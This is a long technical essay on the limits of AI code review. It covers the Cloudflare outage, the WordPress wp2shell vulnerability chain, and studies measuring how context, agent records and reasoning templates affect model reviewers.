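1. At 11:05, engineers deployed a change to the permissions on a cluster of databases. Users normally queried tables in a database named `default`, which in turn drew on underlying tables in another, named `r0`. They already had implicit access to `r0`. The change made this access explicit, so a user who asked the system for a list of columns would now see those in `r0` as well.

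2. A program regularly asked for such a list, using the query below. It specified a table but not a database, because its author had assumed that only `default` would appear. Once the change reached the part of the cluster that answered the query, the result also included the columns from `r0`, which more than doubled the number of rows.

```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features' order by name;
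```

3. The program used the rows to write a file of features, the traits from which a machine-learning model estimates whether a request comes from a bot. The file now contained many duplicates.

4. Cloudflare sent the file to every machine in its network, as it did every few minutes so that it could respond quickly to new kinds of bot.

5. On those machines, the software that handles customers' traffic loaded the file. It had reserved memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample when only about 60 were in use. The new file exceeded the limit.

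6. The newer version of that software had no code to handle the resulting error, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

(Cloudflare doesn't explain how 60 features became more than 200 when the query's output only "more than doubled".)

A reviewer of the permission change would have seen a sensible security improvement that gave users no new access. In its account, Cloudflare does not say whether anyone reviewed the change or whether the query was in the same repository.

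The query and the limit of 200 were both in code, so a very thorough reviewer with access to all of Cloudflare's repositories might have found them. But that reviewer would also have needed to know that both databases had a table of the same name, how many features were in use, and which program loaded the file. These facts describe the running system, and the first two can change without anyone editing the code.

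The effect also varied across the network. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it reached an updated part and a good one when it reached an old part. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which at first made the engineers suspect an attack. Customers still on an older version of the traffic software saw no error pages, but that version gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

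Running the query on one updated part of the cluster and counting the rows would have shown the problem. Cloudflare's automated tests first detected trouble at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in the company's timeline. Finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were confident by 13:37 that the file was responsible, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

### Combination with another change

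Two changes to WordPress, a program that runs a large share of websites, had ordinary purposes and shipped in separate releases. Together they let anyone on the internet take over a standard installation.

Zayne Zhang's *Could Code Review Have Prevented WP2Shell?* traces the first flaw to a request for better cache keys, the labels under which WordPress stores query results for reuse. The edit changed how WordPress handled a setting that excludes particular authors from a list of posts. The old code converted any input to whole numbers before putting it into a database command, but the new code converted only lists and inserted a single piece of text unchanged. Debian's *CVE-2026-60137* confirms that version 6.8 introduced this behaviour. It allowed SQL injection, an attack in which an outsider's text becomes part of a database command.

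In a standard installation, outsiders could not supply such text. According to the discoverer's report, Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), the public interface accepted only a list of whole numbers for this setting and checked it before the faulty code ran. An attacker would have needed a plugin or theme that passed on unchecked input, which is how NVD's *CVE-2026-60137 Detail* describes the flaw.

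Symbiotic Security, a security vendor, argues that a scanner that read only the query file would be correct to report nothing. That standard seems too lenient for reviewers. The diff showed that one kind of input would no longer be converted, and a careful reader could have objected to that without knowing of any way to exploit it, though not have learned from the diff how serious the consequences would be.

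The second change began with a bug report by the user bor0, *HTTP 500 in `wp-json/batch` with specific arguments*. WordPress lets programs send several requests as one batch, and a malformed address in a batch could cause a server error. SergeyBiryukov (2025) committed a fix in August 2025 and explained in the commit message that it was meant to avoid this error. The version WordPress published also included a test with a malformed address. A reviewer would have seen a small bug fix with a test.

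The fix had a flaw of its own. WordPress kept one list recording whether each request had passed its checks and another recording which code should handle it. For a malformed request, the fix added an entry to the first list but not to the second. The entries in the two lists then no longer matched, so WordPress could check a request under one handler's rules and pass it to a different handler. Outsiders could use this to get unchecked text to the author setting, and then become administrators and run code on the server.

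WordPress 6.8 had only the first flaw, while 6.9 had both. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) explains that 6.8 was therefore not exposed to the full attack. Both versions mishandled the author setting, but in a standard installation the effect depended on a different file. WordPress's own notices rate the injection flaw differently. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN766* (2026) reproduces an advisory that rates it as moderate and a release announcement that describes it as high severity.

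The order of the changes also matters. A reviewer could have read the entire repository when the first change was proposed without finding this attack, because the second change did not exist yet. By the time the second was proposed, the repository contained all the evidence, but a reviewer would have had to connect a bug fix in the batch code to a weakness in the query code.

A language model eventually made that connection. Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the WordPress source without its history and asked it to find a way for an anonymous visitor to run code on a typical server. He told it that such a flaw existed, allowed it up to four agents at a time, and asked it to spend at least six hours before giving up. It found the injection, and Kues had it confirm the result on a fresh installation. It then spent about four more hours working out how to use the injection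 to run code. Kues estimated the cost at $25.

This shows that the source contained enough evidence to find the flaw. A reviewer model might still have missed it in an ordinary review of the second change, because it would have had less time and no warning that there was something to find.

A test that sent a malformed request alongside valid ones, and recorded the checks and handler applied to each, would have exposed the mismatch. Waiting for evidence from real websites would have been a poor substitute. Wordfence, a WordPress firewall vendor, saw the first probe at 23:29 UTC on 17 July 2026, the day WordPress released its patches, and an injection attempt 13 minutes later. By 21 July, the US government had added the injection flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

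### Load, concurrency and later dates

An operation that is harmless once may do damage when it happens thousands of times. This happened twice during Cloudflare's outage. The company's debugging tools automatically added information to each unhandled error, and there were so many errors that the tools used enough processor time to slow the network. Later, after engineers had restored the correct file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard. Retries added to the load, and the dashboard did not fully recover until about 15:30, after engineers increased the number of operations it could handle at once.

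A reviewer can sometimes recognise this kind of risk in the code, such as a loop that queries the database once for every customer. Whether the loop causes trouble depends on how many customers there are, and testing it on a small database would not reveal the problem.

Concurrency means that several operations are in progress at the same time. Suppose a program checks that one concert ticket is left and then sells it. If two buyers arrive together, both checks may succeed before either sale is recorded in the database, and the program sells the ticket twice. The code shows that this could happen unless something prevents it. But the database may have a rule against duplicate sales, or the operators may run only one copy of the program and let it serve one buyer at a time. A test with one buyer would pass whether or not these safeguards exist.

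Some effects also appear only on a certain date. For example, a change might make a service reject expired certificates, where a certificate is a file that a computer uses to prove its identity to other computers. Every test passes, and the service works until the certificate on a partner's server expires in March. The expiry date is stored in the certificate, so reading the code would not reveal it. A test that moved the clock forward would reveal the problem only if it used the same certificate.

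### Facts recorded nowhere

Sometimes the evidence does not exist in any file or system the reviewer could inspect. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that the security company Theori had AI coding agents build 28 applications and then scanned them for flaws. The most common kind, accounting for 21% of findings, let someone exhaust a service's resources, for example because nothing limited how many requests a user could make.

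Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, attributes such flaws to a lack of system-level understanding. To judge whether a limit is missing or too high, a model has to know how many requests per second the service should handle and how large an uploaded file may be. These numbers are often not in the code. A reviewer can still object that there is no limit at all, so part of the failure may come from reading the code badly. But if a change sets the limit at 100 requests per second, the reviewer can't tell from the code whether that is enough.

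Even observing the deployed system doesn't fully show what a change will affect. The sales team may have just promised the service to a customer ten times the size of any other, while the logs still show that it has never received more than 40 requests per second. A reviewer could learn of the promise only by asking someone who knows about it or reading a record of it.

### Which access reveals which effect

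Most of these effects become visible in the deployed system, but often only after they have caused harm. Running the changed code in a test can reveal many of them earlier if the test resembles the deployed system in the respect that matters. For xz, the test had to build the package from the release archive, and for Cloudflare, it needed the same databases and permissions as the deployed system.

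| Kind of effect | Location of the evidence | Diff | Repository | Execution | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and packaging (xz) | Release archive and disguised test files | No | Weak cue only | If the test uses the distributed package under the right conditions | Yes, through slow logins |
| Compilation (ML-KEM) | Compiled binary | No | At most, the build options | If someone measures timing or analyses the binary | If someone measures timing |
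| Live state (Cloudflare) | Database permissions and contents, and the number of features in use | No | In part: the query and the limit | If the test has the same databases and permissions | Yes, once the update reaches part of the cluster |
| Combination (WordPress) | Two files altered by separate changes | Each weakness in part, but not the joint effect | Yes, once both changes exist | If a test sends the right batch of requests | Usually only when someone attacks |
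| Load or concurrency | Traffic, amount of data and number of running copies | Sometimes the risk | Often the risk, but not its size | If the test has realistic load | Yes, when the load arrives |
| Later date | Clock and stored expiry dates | Sometimes the rule | Often the rule, but not always the date | If the test moves the clock and has the same stored dates | Yes, on the date, or earlier if someone checks |
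| Facts recorded nowhere | People's knowledge | No | No | No | Current use, but not what the service must handle |

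## How much does reading more of the code help?

In the `check_access` example, a reviewer finds the leak by opening one more file. Security flaws nearly always depend on code elsewhere in the program, but giving models more of that code doesn't reliably improve their reviews, and the studies that measured this disagree.

### Judging a function on its own

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), Risse, Liu and Böhme tested how often a function's own text reveals whether it makes a program vulnerable. Researchers had mostly assumed that it does. Of 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning published at leading venues from 2020 to 2024, 88% defined the task as classifying single functions as vulnerable or secure.

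Risse and his co-authors randomly drew 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets. The functions came from 80 open-source projects, and most were in C. Two security researchers independently studied each function and the patch that had changed it, which took more than 150 hours. They concluded that only 151 of the 300 functions had really been the source of a vulnerability. They then judged that no one could identify the vulnerability in any of those 151 from the function alone. The two agreed on 98% of their labels in this second step before discussing them.

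For example, one function divides by an argument named `num_splits`, so it crashes if a caller passes zero. This is not a flaw if every caller already rules out zero, but the function's text doesn't show whether they do.

The missing context was usually in other functions. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 52% of the vulnerabilities depended on what another function did, and 40% to 47% on the arguments that callers passed. The split between these two categories is partly a convention, because the researchers attributed a flaw to the called function whenever a check in either the caller or the called function would have fixed it. Global variables and macros accounted for 2% to 10%. Type definitions and the program's environment, such as whether a certain file exists on the user's machine, each accounted for at most 3%.

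Risse and colleagues also tried to invent a reasonable program in which each of 90 functions labeled "secure" would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. This shows that a function's text rarely rules out a vulnerability, but it doesn't show how likely one is. The result for the 151 functions also sets a high standard, since a reader who can't see the callers can still suspect a division by zero, but can't confirm it. And a diff shows what a change removes, so it may contain evidence that a function on its own does not.

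Published detectors still scored well on these datasets. To find out how, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without any information about how the code fitted together. They measured F1, which combines recall (the share of vulnerable functions found) with precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable). The classifier scored 86% on one dataset, where the best published detector scored 96%, and 62% on another, where the best scored 68%. On the third it scored only 11%, against 48%. The results show that a high score on the first two datasets is poor evidence that a detector understands the code, though they don't prove that the published detectors relied on word counts.

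They proposed several remedies, such as letting a detector abstain, giving it the whole repository along with the function, or having it report the condition under which the function would be vulnerable. Someone could then check whether the real program meets that condition. For `check_access`, the finding might be "leaks documents if any caller ignores the return value".

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use similar ideas in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*. Their reviewer records what would have to be true for each suspected vulnerability to be real, then looks for evidence in the repository. They also paired 50 of their 89 malicious pull requests with a version containing the complete fix. A reviewer that objects to everything near a security check would object to both versions, so it gains nothing from this test, as with Mohammadi's clean parent runs.

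### Studies that disagree

One might expect more code to mean better reviews. *SWE-PRBench*, the work of a single independent researcher, points the other way. It contains 350 pull requests with the comments that human reviewers made on them, and its author ran eight models on 100 of these. With only the diff and a short summary, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that humans had raised, according to the results table. (The abstract gives the range as 15% to 31%.)

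All eight models scored lower with the fullest input than with the smallest, although the two Mistral models improved slightly between the second and third inputs. Scores fell most on issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, where extra context should have helped most. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on these issues fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when the input included more of the surrounding code.

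The paper attributes the drop to diluted attention, meaning that the model loses track of the changed lines among the unchanged ones. But the fullest input had only about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), 500 more than the smallest, so length alone can hardly explain the drop. The extra context may have displaced part of the diff, because the program that assembled the inputs aimed to give the diff only 40% of the space. The composite score also subtracts points for invented or repetitive comments, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model found fewer issues.

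Trębacz and colleagues found the opposite at OpenAI, where GPT-5 reviewed better once it had the repository and could run code. People judged its comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. Their text gives no figures for the improvement. They also designed their deployed reviewer to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. Comparing that reviewer with others on the share of issues found would therefore be unfair.

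A third study found that extra context made almost no difference. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pull requests in ten programming languages, with 1,505 review comments, of which 391 came from the original human reviews and the rest from language models. Eighty engineers checked the comments and marked how much a reviewer would need to see to make each one. The diff was enough for 754 comments (50%), another 518 (34%) required the rest of the file, and 233 (15%) required the wider repository or the pull request's description.

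These shares look very different from the result for the 151 vulnerable functions, but the tasks also differ. Most review comments don't concern security, and the engineers marked what someone would need to raise an issue, which is less than proving it would take.

Zhang and colleagues gave five models the title, description and diff of each pull request. In some runs they added the three pieces of repository code that most resembled the change, chosen either by shared words (a method called BM25) or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In other runs, the model worked inside Claude Code and decided for itself what to read. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

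| Model | No extra code | BM25 | Embeddings | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 14.5 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 14.0 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 6.8 |

The paper's main results table appears to list the BM25 scores under the wrong models, so the BM25 column in this report corrects the model names. The recall figures in the paper's table match its breakdown by type of comment only if each row is assigned to a different model. The paper's claim that BM25 cut Claude's score by 31% depends on the uncorrected names.

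Adding code chosen for its similarity to the change moved every model's score by less than one point. It helped little even with the 233 comments that need the widest context. On these, Claude's recall was 38.6% without extra code, 38.6% with BM25, and 40.8% with embeddings, while GPT-5.2's fell from 42.9% to 40.3% with BM25 and 41.6% with embeddings. One likely reason is that similar code is often unrelated to the change's effects. A search for text similar to `check_access` might return `check_login` and `check_payment` before `export.py`.

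The models found many of these issues without seeing the rest of the repository. Some comments may have required only the title and description, which every run included, and a good model could have guessed others.

### Fixed text and fetched text

The studies may differ because a fixed block of extra text distracts the model, while code it fetches to answer a specific question helps. This would explain the losses in *SWE-PRBench* and the gains at OpenAI. It would also explain why GitHub Copilot's reviews recovered when new instructions had it look for narrow answers instead of browsing broadly. GitHub's case is the most informative because only the instructions changed.

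*AACR-Bench* fits this pattern less well. Its fixed extra text was nearly harmless, so adding code doesn't always distract a model. Letting the models fetch code themselves helped only Claude, one of the five tested. Claude became far more selective in Claude Code, with precision rising from 8.7% to 39.9% and recall falling from 42.9% to 10.1%. The other four models also gained precision, but too little to make up for the issues they missed. Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models, which may explain part of the difference.

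Several other differences could explain the conflict. The OpenAI comparison and *SWE-PRBench* have no models in common, and *SWE-PRBench* includes older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models in *SWE-PRBench* could only read the code, while GPT-5 could also run it, and running it may have produced much of GPT-5's gain.

The scoring differs too. OpenAI used human judges, whereas *SWE-PRBench* used GPT-5.2 to decide whether each comment matched one by a human reviewer. When a second model repeated this on ten pull requests, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 79% of the comments, and its judgments also gave the smallest input the best score.

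Using human comments as the answer key may matter more. A model that reads more of the repository may raise correct issues that the original reviewers, who had mostly read the diff, never noticed. A benchmark built on those reviewers' comments gives the model no credit for such issues and may lower its score, so useful context could look harmful. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by adding model-generated comments that engineers had checked, but all five models they tested had helped generate those comments.

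The evidence that well-aimed searching helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra text does harm. To test the two claims separately, someone would have to give one model the same code both ways, through searching and as extra text, and have people check all its comments.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

A count of the bad changes a reviewer blocks can include changes it blocked for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues describe a pull request that let users resume a paused run of an AI agent by supplying its identifier. An unchanged part of the program looked up the run without checking which project it belonged to, so a user who had the identifier could resume another project's run and read its conversation. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked the pull request because of how the browser displayed secrets. A programmer who fixed that problem and merged the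 change would still have left other projects' runs exposed.

To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues recorded the real vulnerability in each test case, and the evidence needed to establish it, before grading any reviews. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 malicious pull requests but named the real vulnerability in only 16, so a third of its blocks were for the wrong reason. It named none of the seven vulnerabilities whose evidence was outside the files that the pull request touched, and 16 of the other 24.

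Their own reviewer, PRGuard, tries to narrow the gap by separating suspicion from proof:

1. Before any model reads the change, ordinary software collects related code, such as callers and similar functions that apply the same security check.
2. A model describes what the change does and marks as unknown anything it can't establish.
3. The system compares that description with a small library of known types of flaw. Some entries specify which related code to fetch, such as a caller or a similar endpoint (an address at which the program accepts requests).
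4. A model proposes specific vulnerabilities and lists the evidence that each still lacks.
5. In a separate call, the model tests each proposal against the repository. It can request the definitions of particular functions if it needs them.
6. A fixed rule blocks the pull request if at least one proposal has full support.

PRGuard, running on DeepSeek v4-pro, blocked 22 of the 31 pull requests and named the real vulnerability in 22. It did both and gave the right evidence in 19 cases, compared with 16 for CodeRabbit.

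This comparison favours PRGuard because PRGuard itself, running on GPT-5.5, had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. Of those 12, the DeepSeek version named ten and CodeRabbit named four. Of the other 19, each named 12, and CodeRabbit had more blocks with the right flaw and evidence (12 against nine). Six of CodeRabbit's ten blocks in the first group were for the wrong reason, compared with two of its 14 in the second. So the study shows that the failure occurs in real code, but not that PRGuard is generally the better reviewer.

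Chen and colleagues also varied how much PRGuard could access, using the 19 cases it had not discovered. With only the diff, GPT-5.5 named the vulnerability in 13 cases and supported it with adequate evidence in 6. With the full system, it named 14 and supported 12. DeepSeek named 10 and supported 6 with only the diff, and named 12 and supported 10 with the full system. The full system therefore helped mostly by letting the models prove suspicions they could already form from the diff.

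With the diff alone, GPT-5.5 supported only six of the 19 vulnerabilities. According to the paper's labels, the diff contained all the necessary evidence in 13 cases, so in at least seven the model had the evidence but didn't make the argument. The full system added a separate checking step as well as more code, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The results were different for the 12 pull requests that omitted a necessary check. In ten of them, the evidence lay outside the changed lines. With only the diff, GPT-5.5 blocked one of the 12, for the wrong reason, and DeepSeek blocked none. With the full system, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek blocked five. A missing line is hard to notice in a diff because the reviewer has to know from somewhere else that it should be there.

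Unrestricted search did not solve this either. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent the diff and the whole repository, with no hints, and ran it twice on each of seven malicious changes. It named the vulnerability in three of the four cases where the evidence was in a file the change modified. In the other three cases, the evidence was in code that did a similar job elsewhere, with no call or import linking it to the change. Codex named none of those vulnerabilities, although four of its six runs blocked the change. The cases were hand-picked and too few to give a failure rate, but they show that an agent with access to all the code can still fail to find the part it needs to compare with the change.

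### The author's working record

A coding agent leaves a record of its work, including the original request, its remarks, the commands it ran and their output. A reviewer can use this record to decide where to look. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a second way to convert data in a Python library. The agent remarked that the new path would still use custom conversion functions that users had registered. After reading this remark, a reviewer model registered such a function, ran the new path and found that it ignored the function.

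To test whether such records help in general, Luo and colleagues had three coding agents attempt the same 113 programming tasks, which produced 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol listed each implementation's faults by comparing it with a reference solution that the agents had not seen, which gave 882 reference comments. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every implementation in two review programs, with and without the record, and the researchers measured the share of reference comments it found.

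Without the record, the reviewers' recall averaged 23.0%. The paper calls this condition "diff-only", but the reviewers could also inspect the repository. Access to the full record raised the average to 25.9%, though recall fell slightly for code that GPT-5.6 Sol had written. The reviewers retrieved only about a tenth of the record's text.

Other ways of using the record worked better. The simplest gave the reviewer only the request and the agent's messages, without commands or their output. In another, the reviewer selected useful evidence from the record before looking at the code. In a third, it judged the code first and consulted the record afterwards. In the most elaborate, the reviewer used the record to write a list of questions before reading the code. Each important question cited an event in the record and named a place in the code, a way the code might fail there, and a check to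 try.

| What the reviewer had | Reference comments found | Those explaining a test failure | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff and repository | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Plus messages only | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Plus record, evidence selected first | 27.8% | 31.7% | $0.60–0.91 |
| Plus record, code judged first | 27.1% | 32.5% | $0.71–1.06 |
| Plus record, turned into questions | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

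The third column covers only the 51 comments that explain why an implementation failed its task's official tests, so its percentages are less certain than those in the second.

This is better evidence that well-aimed reading helps than the comparison between benchmarks, because the reviewer model, the code and the record all stayed the same. Turning the record into questions scored 4.5 points higher than giving the reviewer the whole record. It also used about three to six times as many input tokens as review without the record, so extra work may explain part of its lead. But extra work can't explain why the messages alone also beat the full record, since they added little work.

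The record itself may help less than these figures suggest. It includes the original request, which the reviewer without the record never saw, so some of the gain may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. The good result for the messages alone is consistent with that.

Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. The question method produced 1,994 comments and review without the record produced 1,945, so the reviewers using the question method didn't find more faults simply by commenting more. In every combination of coding agent and review program, the reviewer without the record found some faults that the question method missed, so the questions may have drawn reviewers' attention away from other parts of the code.

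A further weakness is that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the reference comments, did the reviewing and judged which comments matched. The researchers did test their method for generating reference comments with GPT-5.5 on 100 human-reviewed pull requests, and it recovered about 81% of the 126 human comments.

### What the repository does not contain

Even a reviewer model that found every relevant line in the repository and correctly predicted what the code does would lack some of the facts it needs. Predicting what code does is difficult, and it is a separate skill from finding the relevant lines.

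Reading more of the code does not always reveal what its developers intended. To show that a missing security check is a flaw, a reviewer needs evidence that the program requires the check, such as a similar endpoint that has it or a written rule. Some repositories contain neither. In that case, an endpoint that shows a document to anyone who asks may be a serious leak or an intentionally public page, and the code could be the same for both. The original request might show which was intended, but it is often in a chat or someone's memory.

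The repository also doesn't determine everything about how the program will be built and run. Two of the 151 vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues confirmed depended on the user's system. Another was in a function in JasPer, an image library, that needs temporary memory. If the build defines the setting `HAVE_VLA`, the function reserves as much memory as it needs. Otherwise it starts with a fixed amount, which a large image can overflow. Builds commonly choose such settings based on what the compiler supports, so the source contains both versions but each compiled copy contains only one. A reviewer with full access to the repository could report that the overflow is possible when `HAVE_VLA` is undefined, but someone would have to check how a particular user's copy was built to find out whether that user is at risk.

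## How well can a model predict what code does without running it?

A reviewer that has opened `export.py` still has to predict what happens when `check_access` returns `False` and the caller ignores it. That prediction takes one step, but models can now make much longer ones. Their results on short programs and on competing bug fixes are the best argument for letting them review by reading alone.

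### Short programs

In the simplest test, a model predicts a program's output for a given input. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran a preliminary study of this kind with deepseek-chat, using 50 problems from CRUXEval and 85 from REval, two older collections of short Python functions. The model's accuracy was 88% on CRUXEval and 89% on REval when it answered directly, and 98% and 100% when it reasoned step by step.

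Liu and Gao also split the model's reasoning into 1,257 claims and checked each one. The 337 claims about the program's structure were all correct. The other 920 were about what happened in a particular run, such as the value of a variable at some point. The model got 3.0% of these wrong on CRUXEval and 0.4% on REval, for instance by miscounting a length or the number of times a loop ran. Several of these errors were in answers whose final output was correct.

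Reviewing code takes more than predicting what it does. In a second preliminary experiment, the same model audited 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one, and judged only 10 pairs correctly. Liu and Gao read its answers and found that its statements about individual lines were almost always true. It failed by overlooking things and misjudging what mattered. Some of the functions may also have depended on code that the model couldn't see.

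### Longer runs

A ten-line program can run for a million steps, so short code isn't always easy to predict. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, one after a short run and one after a longer run on a different input. The other two ask for the values of certain variables during the longer run, partway through a loop and just after it ends.

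In one case, the program loops once over each character in a string of zeros and ones. The short input has five characters and the long one has 1,002. The correct output for the long input is 251502.

The models had no tools, so they could not run anything. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting missing answers as wrong. Reasoning was set to high except in the last row.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
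|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

The first and last rows show how much a model can work out by reasoning when its input fully determines the answer. That condition did not hold for the two companies with the same edit to `check_access`.

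Accuracy still fell on longer runs. On the Python programs, the four models with high reasoning were right on the short input but wrong on the long one 339 times, and the reverse happened 26 times. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer inputs also lead to different branches and larger numbers. The hardest cases came from a routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 questions about it right, and no other model got any right. The routine is real library code, but it can't represent libraries in general.

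A code reviewer rarely needs to know the exact output after 1,002 steps. To find the leak in `export.py`, the reviewer only has to follow one branch. Other flaws require tracking values as they change. Finding the mismatched lists in WordPress is closer to the questions about values inside a loop, where the models did worse.

### Comparing two fixes for the same bug

Real reviews concern changes to large repositories. The most favourable evidence at that scale comes from *Agentic Code Reasoning*, a study at Meta by Ugare and Chandra (2026). They gave a model two patches, or sets of edits, meant to fix the same bug and asked whether the project's tests would give the same results with both.

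The question here is whether the patches pass and fail the same tests, so running the tests gives a reliable answer key. Whether the patches behave alike on every possible input is a broader question that no general method can decide.

The model worked as an agent that could search and read the repository for up to 100 steps. It could not run the project's code or tests, but it could run small Python scripts of its own to check how the language behaves.

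Ugare and Chandra compared an ordinary prompt, which asked for an explanation and a yes or no, with a template that the model had to fill in:

1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each relevant test, say whether it passes with the first patch, and trace the code to show why. Do the same for the second patch.
3. Compare the two results.
4. Name a test that gives different results, or argue that no such test exists.
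5. Draw the conclusion from the definition of equivalence.

### A function with a familiar name

One of their examples comes from Django, the website framework mentioned earlier. Django has a method that writes a year as two digits, and it went wrong for years before 1000. Here are two proposed fixes:

```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # patch 2
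```

For the year 476, Patch 2 divides by 100, keeps the remainder, 76, and writes it as two digits. Patch 1 seems to give the same result, because Python's built-in `format` function would turn 476 into `0476` and `[-2:]` would keep the last two characters, `76`. With the ordinary prompt, the model reasoned this way and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

But the file that both patches edit, `dateformat.py`, contains its own function named `format`:

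```
def format(value, format_string):
    df = DateFormat(value)
    return df.format(format_string)
```

When Python looks up a name, it searches the current function, then the file, and only then the built-in functions. Patch 1 therefore calls Django's `format` and passes it the number 476 instead of the date it requires. In Django's notation, the `d` in `04d` means the day of the month. A number has no day, so the program stops with an error. Patch 1 fails the test for early years, and patch 2 passes it.

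The template required the model to trace the test through each patch, so it looked up where `format` came from, found the definition at line 340, and gave the right answer. The model could have found the definition with the ordinary prompt too, but that prompt let it rely on what `format` usually means.

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open-source models the written rules of a small programming language and asked whether a program would run or break one of the rules, for example by dividing by zero. In some versions of the test, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction. The models did especially badly on those versions, which suggests that they kept reading the symbols as they had learned them in training. They also did worse on longer and more complex programs.

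### What the template improved

Ugare and Chandra first used 170 pairs of patches they had chosen for their difficulty. In many pairs, the patches looked alike but only one fixed the bug. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 78.2% of the pairs correctly with the ordinary prompt and 88.8% with the template, which took about 2.8 times as many steps.

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published percentages imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, the number of equivalent pairs that the model wrongly called different fell from 22 to 7. The number of real differences it missed, which can become false approvals in a security review, fell only from 15 to 12.

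The second test used 200 patches written by a coding agent, half of them correct. Ugare and Chandra did not select these patches for difficulty. A model had to judge whether each patch was equivalent to the project's official fix.

| What the model had | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem description and both patches, one call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full files that the patches modify | 82.0% | 87.5% |
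| Repository search, ordinary prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Repository search, template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A program that only measured how similar the two texts were reached 73%, though Ugare and Chandra chose the cut-off that worked best on this test. Opus did little better with the full files or free search than with the patches alone. Adding the template to free search raised the score by six points, which fits the earlier evidence that models gain more from targeted reading than from extra text.

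The 93% does not measure the accuracy of ordinary code review, because the model had a correct fix to compare with and could read the tests written to expose the bug. A reviewer of an ordinary pull request usually has no correct fix. The verifier in *Dockerless* (2026) also starts from a reference patch, which it uses to write questions for other agents to investigate in the repository. The method in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) is closer to ordinary review. An agent infers suitable inputs from the description of the bug and simulates its own patch on them, even if no test can run.

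Ugare and Chandra also acknowledge that the models may have seen some of these bugs in training. That could raise all the scores, although it matters less for comparisons between prompts.

The template did not help every model on every task. When Ugare and Chandra asked models to find the faulty lines in 90 Java bugs, Opus improved with the template, but Sonnet did slightly worse on all six measures.

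### A stricter test of rejection

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on newer tasks, and the results with ordinary agents were much less encouraging. On SWE-bench-Live, one of the paper's two collections of patches, GLM-5 as an ordinary agent had an F1 score of 0.256 for rejecting bad patches, and Qwen3-Next-80B had 0.032. This score is more informative about false approvals than accuracy is, because an agent that accepts nearly everything can still have fairly high accuracy if most of the patches are good.

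He and colleagues then used ordinary software to control the record of evidence. The model proposes entries, and the software determines whether to admit them and whether they are enough for a verdict. For example, it blocks the model from accepting a patch if the record contains a predicted test failure or if a required part of the analysis is missing. With this system, GLM-5's score rose to 0.543 and Qwen3-Next-80B's to 0.496. The system also did better than Meta's template on every measure of patch acceptance they reported.

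Models with these scores still make many mistakes. When a model cites a line of code, the software checks that the line exists but not that the model has understood it. The model could cite line 340 of `dateformat.py` and still describe the function there incorrectly.

### Why the remaining predictions failed

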